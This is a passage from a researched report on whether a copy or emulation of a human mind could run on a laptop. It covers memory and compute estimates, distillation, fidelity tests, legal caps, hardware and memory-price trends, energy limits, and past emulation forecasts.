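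A person's memories are mostly facts of this kind, since no general knowledge of the world reveals the name of somebody's first teacher. Li cites estimates that a network stores 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. Applied to the two extremes of what a person might hold, they give:

- **Landauer's billion bits**, which measure what people can show they remember, need 250 to 500 million parameters. A phone can hold that many.
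- **The lasting strengths of all the synapses**, at 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, need 200 to 400 trillion parameters, more than the brain has synapses.

The best laptop could hold about 256 billion parameters at four bits each. By the same estimates, that is enough for at least 500 times Landauer's figure, but less than a hundredth of the synapse strengths. Li's result therefore doesn't rule out a mind on a laptop, but makes it depend on how much of a person is arbitrary detail, which nobody has measured. Landauer's figure is surely too low, because it covers only what people can report, while most differences in synapse strength may never affect anything a person does.

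Distillation also tends to pass on skills better than facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) studied distillation after a model's main training but before developers turn it into an assistant. The standard method made students better at reasoning but worse at recalling facts. A modified method reduced this trade-off, and distillation during the main training improved both abilities. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) argues that students trained on a teacher's long worked solutions mainly learn how to organise a chain of reasoning, and can do so even when the facts in the examples are wrong. A person distilled in the same way might reason like the original but have patchy and partly invented memories. This would be hard to notice, because the copy would describe the invented memories as fluently as the real ones.

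### Room to shrink

Carlsmith estimates that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to do anything a brain can do. The richer 2025 model needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s even when it skips idle synapses, so replacing it with a trained network might cut the arithmetic 300-fold. A trained network can also use the special circuits in AI chips that a brain simulation has to leave idle. On an H100, these are some fifteen times faster than the circuits the simulation uses. Brains also seem to have a good deal of spare capacity, since some patients who lose large parts of the brain to surgery or injury can still think, speak and recognise their families.

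Matching a brain's abilities is a lower standard than matching a person, though. Patients with brain damage often change, and relatives may describe someone who passes every clinical test as a different person.

A more serious problem is that a compressed copy, like an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules, could seem right at first and drift later. What a person notices affects what they learn, which affects what they notice next, so small differences could grow. The training data can't fully cover this, because the copy will have experiences the original never had. Nobody has data on how quickly the differences would grow, but compression that removes whatever has no visible effect today is likely to remove some things that would have mattered in a year.

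A fair standard, however, is that the copy should differ from the original no more than two runs of the original differ from each other, since those runs would also diverge if they had slightly different random noise or met different people. Checking this over a year means running the full emulation twice for a year alongside the copy, which would cost about $700 million at the price above. A company that meant to sell millions of copies might pay that, but a hobbyist with a laptop couldn't.

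### Testing the copy

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose two sets of tests to measure an emulation's fidelity, which they define as the degree to which its characteristics correspond to those of the original person. Both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, and they assume that emulation will succeed.

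One set of tests measures the network's activity: how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how the firing of different cells is correlated, and how the network responds to a stimulus. The other covers the person, using standard psychological tests of memory, attention, planning, language and social understanding. Linssen and Koene add personal tests, such as retrieving specific memories and working in the person's own field of expertise. The emulation should match the original's scores, not exceed them, so an emulation of somebody with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

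A network distilled from the brain model's behaviour has no neurons to compare with the original's, so engineers can check it only with the psychological tests. If they distil the model region by region, they can also compare the spikes that pass from one region to another.

The psychological tests are also a weak check on memory. Suppose examiners ask a copy 1,000 randomly chosen questions about the person's life and it gets every one right. They can be 95% confident that it would get fewer than about 0.3% of such questions wrong. If a person's billion bits of memory amount to 100 million facts of ten bits each, 0.3% is 300,000 facts. Losing that many might not matter much if they were scattered trivia, but it would if they were all about one person or one year, and a random sample could easily miss a gap like that.

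A student network trained on the tests themselves will pass them, much as small language models tuned to benchmarks score well on those benchmarks. Examiners would need questions that the developer has never seen. The emulated person could write them privately, which is probably the best use of the full emulation once the student exists.

Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient", and say nobody has agreed on which tests to include or what score would be good enough. They suggest testing soon after the upload, because becoming an emulation would itself change a person's needs and goals. A compressed copy is better compared with the full emulation than with the living person, because the emulation has already gone through that change. An early test would miss slow drift, though. Linssen and Koene also worry that running a mind for a long time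 at too low a fidelity could damage it, and they think the operator might then be legally to blame.

### Whether a cap would count the copy

Under the field's definition, a student network trained only on behaviour is a simulation of the person, not an emulation. A copy made region by region is harder to classify. With pinhead-sized regions, it still follows the brain's signals in some detail and looks like a coarse emulation, but with only two regions it is nearly the same as a copy of behaviour. The definition doesn't specify how small the regions must be for the copy to count as an emulation.

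A law that capped emulations in this strict sense would have a loophole, because anyone with one licensed emulation could distil it and run as many student networks as they liked. A law covering every program that behaves like a particular person would close the loophole, but it would also apply to a chatbot that imitates a dead relative's letters.

If the cap is meant to stop one owner from gaining too much power through copied workers, it should count distilled copies, because they do the same work. But an ordinary AI system that did the work equally well would raise the same worry, and a cap on only copied people wouldn't cover it.

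If the purpose is to prevent suffering, the answer depends on whether the student can feel anything. Some philosophers think that a mind's experience depends on how its parts affect one another, in which case a student trained on behaviour might complain of pain without feeling any. Others think that the same outward behaviour is enough. Behavioural tests can't settle this, because a student trained to react as the person would will report pain whether or not it feels any.

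A copy that has drifted into being a different person still counts toward the cap, if it is a person at all. A poor copy may even need more protection than a good one. Linssen and Koene warn that cheaper, lower-fidelity emulations could be prone to mental disorders, perhaps including some that don't exist in nature. The smallest copies, the ones that fit on consumer hardware, are the most likely to be low-fidelity.

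## What laptops can hold and how fast they improve

A compressed copy of a person may one day fit on a laptop, but the brain model itself is tens of thousands of times too large. The table compares the best laptop of 2026 with an emulation that can learn and skips idle synapses, assuming one spike per neuron per second.

| | One mind | Best laptop | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 30,000 |
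| Memory | 5.4 PB | 128 GB | 42,000 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 36–109 PB/s | 600 GB/s | 60,000–180,000 |

A good laptop falls short in memory and speed by fairly similar factors, because it happens to have roughly the balance of the two that a brain model needs. The shortfalls have not shrunk evenly, because arithmetic has improved much faster than memory. In 2026 memory also became several times more expensive.

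### Rates of improvement

Most published trends cover data-centre chips. They are still a reasonable guide to laptops, because manufacturers now put similar circuits in both. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted growth rates to the specifications of 102 Nvidia chips released up to 2025. For the fastest chip of each year, the yearly gains were:

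| | Per chip | Per dollar | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 69% | 37% | 55% |
| Memory size | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% | 6% | 19% |

Two of the nine values, speed per dollar and memory per watt, follow from the paper's other rates. The amount of fast memory a dollar buys grows 6% a year, so it doubles in about 12 years. Each new chip held much more memory than the last, but launch prices also rose 23% a year.

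Other estimates of the arithmetic trends are similar. Using the prices buyers paid, Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found somewhat slower gains in energy efficiency than Del Sozzo and colleagues did.

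All these figures measure the speed of special circuits that multiply blocks of numbers, which a brain simulation can't use. The arithmetic it can use has improved far less. An H100, from 2022, does 67 × 10¹² such operations per second on 700 watts, or about 10¹¹ per joule. A Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, does about 83 × 10¹² on 1,100 watts, which is fewer per joule. Nvidia has specialized its chips for AI in other ways too. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that their speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise work, peaked with the H100 and has fallen since.

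Even the AI circuits have improved more slowly than the long trend. Based on the specifications Del Sozzo and colleagues list, the Blackwell Ultra does about 2 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. That is a gain of about 13% a year, compared with 55% for the long trend. Much of the advertised progress came from moving to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, and going below four bits can add little more.

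The best recent laptop example is Nvidia's RTX Spark, a 2026 chip for which Nvidia advertises 10¹⁵ operations per second and up to 128 gigabytes of memory. Engadget's *NVIDIA's RTX Spark is an AI "superchip"* puts its maximum power at 80 watts. On paper, a laptop with this chip already reaches the speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. But The Decoder's *Nvidia pitches RTX Spark* notes that the advertised speed is a theoretical best case, for 4-bit numbers when half the entries are zero and the chip skips them. For 16-bit numbers with nothing to skip, the speed should be about an eighth of that, and for brain simulation it is lower still.

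The memory capacity of top laptops has hardly grown. RTX Spark supports up to 128 gigabytes, the same as Apple's older M4 Max. Nvidia also sells a small desktop computer with 128 gigabytes and a chip closely related to RTX Spark. Nvidia lists the computer's memory bandwidth as 273 gigabytes per second, half the M4 Max's 546.

### Memory prices in 2026

AI data centres bought so much memory in 2026 that everyone else paid far more for it. In December 2025, TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge to Persist in 1Q26* (2025) already described laptop brands raising prices and cutting specifications. Two months later, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that contract prices for ordinary working memory would rise 90–95% in one quarter, and that PC memory prices would at least double.

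Prices kept rising after that, though more slowly. In September the laptop maker Schenker reported that laptop memory modules cost six times as much as a year earlier (Morales 2026, *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months*). The research firm Counterpoint estimates that makers' industry-wide revenue from working memory rose 369% in the year to the third quarter, while shipments rose about 4% (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets*). The average price per unit of memory therefore rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier.

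EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists quarterly forecasts that add up to a further 8% to 31% rise in DRAM prices over 2027. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that the research firm IDC expects the memory shortage to last until late 2028 and shipments of personal computers to fall 11.2% in 2027. Laptops with only 8 gigabytes of memory are still on sale because of the shortage, and James (2026), in *RAM prices are crazy high*, advises readers not to buy them.

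Ordinary progress of 6% a year would take about 32 years to undo a sixfold price rise, but the reversal will probably come sooner because prices can fall quickly once new factories open. The shortage matters most for the typical laptop, which will probably have little more memory in 2028 than in 2025. Buyers willing to pay can still get the largest model.

TrendForce forecasts that HBM4, the newest kind of fast memory for data centres, will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At that price, 5.4 petabytes for one mind would cost $130 million to $240 million, not counting processors. If a mind could be stored at one byte per synapse, its memory would cost $4 million to $7.5 million.

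### The memory wall

Computer engineers call the widening gap between processor and memory speeds the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, processors' peak speed tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth rose 1.6 times and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4 times. At those rates, over ten years processors become 243 times faster, while memory bandwidth grows about 10 times and link bandwidth about 5 times. A program that kept its processor fully busy at the start of the decade would use less than 5% of the processor's peak speed at the end if memory bandwidth limited it.

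Memory size has also fallen behind computing speed. The older Earth Simulator had about a quarter of a byte of memory for each operation it could do per second, while El Capitan has about 0.003 bytes, roughly 80 times less. A learning emulation that skips idle synapses needs about 0.009 bytes, so El Capitan would run out of memory well before it reached its top speed.

Much of the gap comes from wiring. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but sending a signal along a millimetre of wire still takes about the same energy. That energy depends on the wire's capacitance, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found no meaningful fall in the capacitance of chip wiring between 2007 and 2022. They estimate that one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and that reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5,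 so fetching a 16-bit number takes some 500 times as much energy as operating on it.

Laptops are poorly suited to brain simulation because they do arithmetic much faster than they move data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that compared several kinds of neuron simulation, from point neurons to cells with many compartments. It found that the main obstacles in all of them were memory bandwidth and the delay in passing messages between chips. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the program does about 100 operations and moves about 64 bytes, or roughly 1.5 operations per byte. The best laptop can do about 33 useful operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so delivering spikes would use about a twentieth of its arithmetic capacity.

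A trained network that replaced the brain model would also be limited by how fast the computer can read its memory. If the network filled 128 gigabytes and used every parameter at every step, a laptop that reads 600 gigabytes per second could run fewer than five steps per second, and Nvidia's small desktop only two. That might be enough for slow conversation, but not for catching a ball. Designs that use only a small part of the network at each step avoid most of this delay.

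### The power a laptop can use

A laptop can't get rid of much more than 100 watts of heat without becoming too hot or too loud to use, and few laptop batteries could supply that much for even an hour. More efficient chips are the only way to get more computing out of the same case. The efficiency a mind requires is its speed divided by the power available:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 100 W = 10¹³ operations per joule

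6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s ÷ 100 W = 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule

Laptops are getting close to the lower figure, which is for a program that only matches a brain's abilities. The best laptop does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per joule of the kind a brain simulation uses, which is 50 times too few. A trained network can use the AI circuits, where RTX Spark should reach about 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers and 1.25 × 10¹³ by the most favorable measure. These are peak figures, and real programs do worse because of data movement and idle circuits. To allow for this, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much machine thinking the world's energy could support, assumes 10¹² operations per joule for AI chips in 2026. At that efficiency, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take a kilowatt.

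The higher figure, for the brain model, is 30,000 times what the best laptop manages on suitable arithmetic, and it leaves out the energy needed to move data. Delivering spikes moves about 11 petabytes per second, which alone would use about 440 kilowatts at 5 picojoules per bit. If all the synapses were on the processor chip, moving each bit would take about 0.6 picojoules, and delivering spikes would still use more than 50 kilowatts.

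### How efficient silicon could become

Landauer's limit, the least energy that erasing one bit must release as heat, depends only on the temperature:

*E* = *k*·*T*·ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. A 100-watt laptop could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²² bits per second. Real chips operate far below this limit, partly because a switch that used so little energy would often flip by accident.

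Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary digital chips. They assumed that a reliable switch needs between 10 and 350 times Landauer's minimum energy. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during each operation, so one operation takes at least 30 switches, and control circuits could raise that to 3,000. They added the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors, using projections of how short the wires and how low the voltages could become. Their central estimate, from thousands of random combinations of values in these ranges, was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule.

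The energy of a multiplication rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴, about 200 times what the H100 achieves. If efficiency kept doubling every 1.6 years, as it has for Nvidia's best chips, the industry would reach the ceiling in the mid-2030s. If it doubled every 2.7 years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite for graphics chips generally, the industry would get there in the early 2040s.

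The next table compares the estimates of a mind's computing needs with the 16-bit ceiling for a laptop that uses all of its 100 watts for arithmetic.

| What the program does | FLOP/s | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a brain's abilities (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 3% of it |
| Simulates simple neurons, skipping idle synapses | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 times over |
| Matches a brain's abilities (top of Carlsmith's range) | 10¹⁷ | 3.4 times over |
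| Simulates five-compartment neurons, skipping idle synapses | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 11 times over |
| The same with learning and overheads | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 21 times over |
| Updates every synapse at every tick | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 480 times over |
| Simulates 10,000 compartments per neuron | 10²¹ | 34,000 times over |
| Simulates the cell's chemistry | 10²⁵ | 340 million times over |

The ceiling is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the rows up to 10¹⁷ could be possible. At 6 × 10¹⁷ the chance is roughly 3%, if errors in the estimate follow a bell curve. Storing some quantities in fewer than 16 bits would help, but a neuron's voltage probably needs more. At 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and above, no laptop built from conventional silicon will ever run the mind in real time.

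Landauer's limit alone rules out ordinary circuits for the last two rows. At 10²¹ operations per second, a 100-watt machine could erase at most 35 bits per operation, while a 16-bit multiplication switches around 480 transistors. At 10²⁵, it would have to do about 300 operations for each bit it erased.

The ceiling is probably too high for a brain simulation, because Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and left out memory access. But it assumes that the simulation runs in real time on 100 watts. If energy were the only limit, a perfected laptop could run a mind that needed 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at a twentieth of normal speed. A desktop computer that draws a kilowatt could run the five-compartment model at nearly full speed, if it also had enough memory.

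Other kinds of chip might exceed the ceiling. Ho and colleagues excluded analog circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits release as heat with each switch. They note that reversible designs are very hard to make in today's silicon. None of these is close to replacing the processor in a consumer laptop.

### Neuromorphic chips

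Like the brain, neuromorphic chips keep each synapse's data next to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a spike arrives. Both features save energy on the data movement that makes brain simulation demanding.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Power for a brain's synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM TrueNorth, one chip (2014) | 1 million | 256 million | 0.07 W | 46 kW |
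| Intel Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 W | 3.5 MW |

Hala Point contains 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips in a box about the size of a microwave oven. Each chip holds up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses and accounts for a little over two watts of the machine's maximum power. Synapses are the tighter limit, since a human brain's neurons would fit in about 75 Hala Points but its synapses would need 1,300.

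TrueNorth looks 75 times better, but it does much less. Its synapses are on–off switches that the chip can't change as it runs, so it could not learn. Even so, a brain's worth of these chips would draw 460 times as much power as a laptop can.

SpiNNaker2, the successor to Manchester's SpiNNaker machine, is closer to an ordinary computer. Each chip has 152 processor cores, which together simulate about 150,000 neurons, and 2 gigabytes of ordinary memory. At 16 bytes per synapse, that memory holds about 125 million synapses, so a human brain would take about 1.4 million chips. The chips use less power when the network is less active, because idle cores can slow down. Even if each chip averaged a tenth of a watt, together they would draw 136 kilowatts.

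These chips show that better design can save a lot of energy, but it has done less for memory. Data held next to the processor takes up much more chip area per bit than data in separate memory chips, so designs that move less data need more silicon for the same brain. Neuromorphic machines are also rare research equipment, so anyone who wanted to run a mind on one would first have to get hold of one.

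### The brain as a small machine

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, takes up a little over a litre and runs on about 20 watts. It is lighter than many laptops and uses a fifth of the power. A mind evidently fits in a machine of that size, so no law of physics forbids a laptop-sized object from running one in real time.

The brain is much more energy-efficient than present chips. Sharma divides the usual estimates of the brain's computing speed, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, by its power use of 20 watts and gets 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. That is 50 to 5,000 times the efficiency the paper assumes for AI chips. The estimated limit for 16-bit silicon falls within this range, well below the top.

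This comparison is partly circular, though, because nobody has counted the brain's operations. The figure used for the brain is the number of operations a computer would need to do the same job, so the harder the brain is to emulate, the more efficient it appears. If an emulation takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same method puts the brain's efficiency at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, above even the 4-bit ceiling.

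The main weakness of using the brain as proof that an emulation could be small is that simulating a physical process usually takes far more energy than the process itself. The current in a synapse fades because ions move and channels close, without the cell calculating anything. To simulate this, a digital program has to look up the synapse, compute an exponential and write the result back. We can therefore infer little about how much power a simulated brain would need from the fact that a real one runs on 20 watts.

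The brain uses less than one picojoule for each spike that a synapse receives, while a conventional computer uses about five picojoules to read a single bit from memory. Synapses are also packed throughout the brain's volume, and blood carries away their heat, whereas processors are thin, flat sheets that cool mainly through their surfaces.

At 20 watts, Landauer's limit allows a brain to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, so thinking itself can't require 10²⁵ irreversible operations per second. If a simulation needs that many, most of them go into simulating the brain's chemistry, which the brain itself doesn't have to compute.

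A machine could come close to the brain's efficiency if it worked more like the brain, with physical components acting as synapses. To run a particular person, the owner would have to set about 170 trillion of these components to match that person's synapses, and the machine would have to adjust them as the person learned. Such a machine might eventually be the size of a laptop. The mind would not run on the laptops people already own, so a government could watch the factories that made these machines long before they became common in homes.

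## When one mind could fit on a laptop

A three-terabyte trained copy of a person would fit on the best laptop in about 2045 if memory keeps getting cheaper at the pace of the 2010s. A model of the brain itself would not fit until the 2080s. Even then the laptop would run it far slower than real time, because ordinary silicon would have reached its energy limit decades earlier. Both dates depend on when laptops have enough memory, which forecasters in 2008 and 2014 expected to be the easy part.

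### The formula and the rates

If a quantity grows tenfold every *D* years, the wait until a device has enough of it is:

years = *D* × log₁₀(what the mind needs ÷ what the device has)

A mind needs both speed and memory, so the formula gives two dates and the later one decides.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives growth in speed per dollar of 49% a year, or tenfold in 5.8 years. The slower variant uses the growth in speed per chip that Rahman measured in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which is 36% a year, or tenfold in 7.5 years. At a fixed 100 watts, a laptop's speed can in the long run grow only as fast as its energy efficiency, which Rahman puts at 40% a year, between the other two rates.

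Bergal (2020) found that the price of a gigabyte of memory fell tenfold every five years on average between 1957 and 2020, but much more slowly after 2010. At the pace since 2010, a tenfold fall would take 14 years according to one dataset and 18.5 according to another. The second dataset comes from a market research firm's graph of unknown origin, so this report uses 14 years as the current rate and 18.5 as the slower one.

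The starting point is the best laptop of 2026, which has 128 gigabytes of memory and can perform 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of the arithmetic that a brain simulation can use. A trained network can also use the laptop's AI circuits, which reach about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

### Three kinds of mind

The first case is a functional copy, a network trained to behave like the person. It needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for matching a brain's abilities, and 3 terabytes of memory. The memory figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured how small such a copy could be. That is enough memory for six trillion parameters at four bits each, compared with the roughly one trillion Schons gives for the largest AI models of late 2025.

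The second case is the five-compartment brain model after the software savings, including the removal of many weak synapses. The third is the same model without those savings. Schons's estimate for a human model, 1 to 3 petabytes and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, is close to the third case.

For the compressed brain model, the calculation is:

speed: 5.8 × log₁₀(6 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 2 × 10¹³) = 5.8 × 4.48 ≈ 26 years

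memory: 14 × log₁₀(2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.28 × 10¹¹) = 14 × 4.19 ≈ 59 years

The table gives the dates for all three, with the slower variant in brackets.

| Mind | Needs | Fast enough | Enough memory | Runs in real time on the best laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional copy | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 3 TB (assumed) | 2031 (2033) | 2045 (2051) | 2045 (2051) |
| Compressed brain model | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 2 PB | 2052 (2060) | 2085 (2104) | **Energy limit first**, about 2044 (2050) |
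| Uncompressed brain model | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 2.7 PB | 2060 (2070) | 2087 (2106) | **Energy limit first**, about 2044 (2050) |

Ho and colleagues estimated an energy limit for conventional chips that comes to about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers on 100 watts. At the current rate of improvement, a laptop would reach that limit in 2044 and stop getting faster. A laptop could still run the compressed model at a twentieth of normal speed from about 2085, when the model would fit in memory.

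The estimates of when a laptop will be fast enough to run the two brain models are probably too early. The arithmetic speed that a brain simulation can use rose only 24% between the H100 chip of 2022 and the Blackwell Ultra of 2025. At that pace, a tenfold gain would take 32 years, and a laptop would not be fast enough for the compressed model until about 2170.

The compressed model needs at least 60,000 times the memory bandwidth of the best laptop. If laptop bandwidth grew 30% a year, as it has for each year's fastest data-centre chip, laptops would have enough in 42 years, still sooner than they would have enough memory capacity.

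### How the date moves

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter for the functional copy.

| Changed assumption | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| Memory gets ten times cheaper every 5 years, the average for 1957–2020 | 2033 |
| Memory gets ten times cheaper every 18.5 years | 2051 |
| Memory gets 6% cheaper a year, as in data-centre chips | 2080 |
| Memory prices first fall back sixfold to their 2025 level | 2034 |
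| The copy needs 12.5 GB | 2031 |
| The copy needs 100 TB, enough for the strengths of all the synapses | 2066 |
| The laptop is an ordinary one with 16 GB | 2058 |
| Chips improve 36% a year, not 49% | 2045 |
| The copy needs 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, not 10¹⁵ | 2045 |

The speed assumptions don't affect the date, because a laptop would be fast enough years before it had enough memory. The date shifts by up to 47 years depending on how quickly memory gets cheaper, and by 35 years depending on the size of the copy.

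The 12.5-gigabyte row comes from the essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. It argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, although it has 100 trillion synapses. It also treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on the speed general intelligence would need. If both figures applied to a copy of a person, the best laptop of 2026 would already have enough memory and speed to run one.

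According to a reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, signals in the brain are sparse, so a graphics chip would spend most of its operations on zeros. The reply puts the real requirement nearer 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above the energy ceiling for a laptop. This is a good objection to networks that keep the brain's wiring pattern, but a student network can have whatever shape suits the chip. The essay's memory figure is less reliable than its compute figure when applied to a copy of a particular person, because the essay is only about what intelligence requires.

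The most important assumption is that a functional copy is good enough. If only the brain model will do, the answer for a conventional laptop running in real time changes from 2045 to no date at all.

### The 2008 forecasts

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap used the same kind of formula. They expected that by 2019 one million dollars would buy 8,000 terabytes of memory, enough for their spiking model of a human brain. That is 12.5 cents per gigabyte, and the real price in 2019 was about forty times higher.

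| | Price per gigabyte | One million dollars buys | Cost of 8,000 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2019 | $0.125 | 8,000 TB | $1 million |
| Shop price, May 2019 | $5.30 | 190 TB | $42 million |
| Shop price, August 2026 | $12 | 83 TB | $96 million |
| Wholesale price of an older type, October 2026 | $27.50 | 36 TB | $220 million |

The 2019 price is from DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, a technology college's running list of memory prices. TechPowerUp's *PC Memory Prices in Free Fall, Time to Upgrade* (2019) reported 32-gigabyte kits from $144 that April, or $4.50 per gigabyte, so the list is about right. The August 2026 price is from Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026). The wholesale price is from 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026), a Chinese news report, and is for one-gigabyte chips of DDR4, the previous generation of memory. The same chips cost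 $2.90 in June 2016.

The forecast was wrong because it assumed that memory prices would fall faster than they did. DigiPen lists memory at $20 per gigabyte in April 2008, when 8,000 terabytes would have cost $160 million. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that memory per dollar would grow tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, the cost would fall 160-fold, to $1 million, in 4.8 × log₁₀(160) = 10.6 years, which gives their date of 2019. But between April 2008 and May 2019 the price fell only from $20 to $5.30 per gigabyte, a rate at which a tenfold fall takes 19 years. Their rate fitted the previous decades well, so anyone extrapolating in 2008 would probably have made the same mistake.

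If memory prices fall tenfold every 14 years, a million dollars would buy 8,000 terabytes in about 2042 starting from the 2019 price, or 2054 starting from the 2026 price. The shortage has therefore set progress back about twelve years, at least until prices fall again. TechSpot reports that charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire show memory back at 2007 prices. DigiPen's list suggests a smaller setback, with memory at $15 per gigabyte in April 2011 and $12.50 in April 2018.

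The speed forecasts were more accurate. The roadmap estimated that a million dollars would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019 if computing power followed the supercomputer trend, or in 2042 if it followed the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 date is too early because every date in that column is extrapolated from Roadrunner, which reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million. With a million dollars, the same trend of tenfold growth every 3.7 years reaches 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in about 2026.

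In 2022 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 graphics card at $1,600, with a peak speed of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A million dollars' worth of these cards had a combined peak of about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, some fifty times the cautious forecast and slightly below the corrected optimistic one. Memory fell far short of the only forecast made for it.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to turn the roadmap into odds. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for everything uncertain, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each result occurs. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios with these inputs:

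- **Level of detail.** The average is around detailed electrophysiology, which the roadmap put at 10²² FLOP/s, with a typical spread of one level either way.
- **Budget.** The project spends between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, with every order of magnitude equally likely.
- **Computing power per dollar.** Each scenario fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data, so growth eventually levels off.
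- **Scanning.** Serious work starts at some point in the next 30 years and takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
- **Neuroscience.** Turning a scan into a working model starts at the same time and has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

An emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all in place. In 20% of scenarios, computers never become powerful enough. Among the rest, the median arrival date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of these scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

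Sandberg also tried older price data and a curve that never levels off.

| Version | Median date | Middle half of dates | Hardware comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% |
| Older price data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% |
| Growth that never levels off | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Nearly always |

The last version gives the latest date because its curve follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg concludes that the alternatives don't change the results drastically, but this seems to understate the effect on the median, which shifts by half a century depending on the curve. He acknowledges that the inputs are mostly his own guesses, and the paper is mainly useful for showing how those guesses interact.

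Two of those inputs now look wrong, and they shift the estimated date in opposite directions. The average requirement of 10²² FLOP/s is about 16,000 times what the compressed brain model needs, a difference that takes 24 years to cover at today's rate of progress. But Sandberg's model ignores memory, because he thought computers would very likely have enough storage many years before they had enough speed. On current trends, they will have enough speed before they have enough memory in all three cases above.

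The hardware curves also vary enormously, with the middle 90% spanning 37 orders of magnitude by 2100. The top of that range is about 3 × 10⁵² operations per second per dollar. Sandberg cites a physical limit of 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, so a dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of the best computer that physics allows. Results that depend on the most optimistic curves deserve very little weight.

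### Overshoot and energy

Sandberg uses "overshoot" to mean the number of emulations that one million dollars of hardware could run when the first emulation becomes possible. He chose that sum because an emulation at that price would begin to compete with human workers. A large overshoot would also allow very fast emulations, if the hardware can split up the work.

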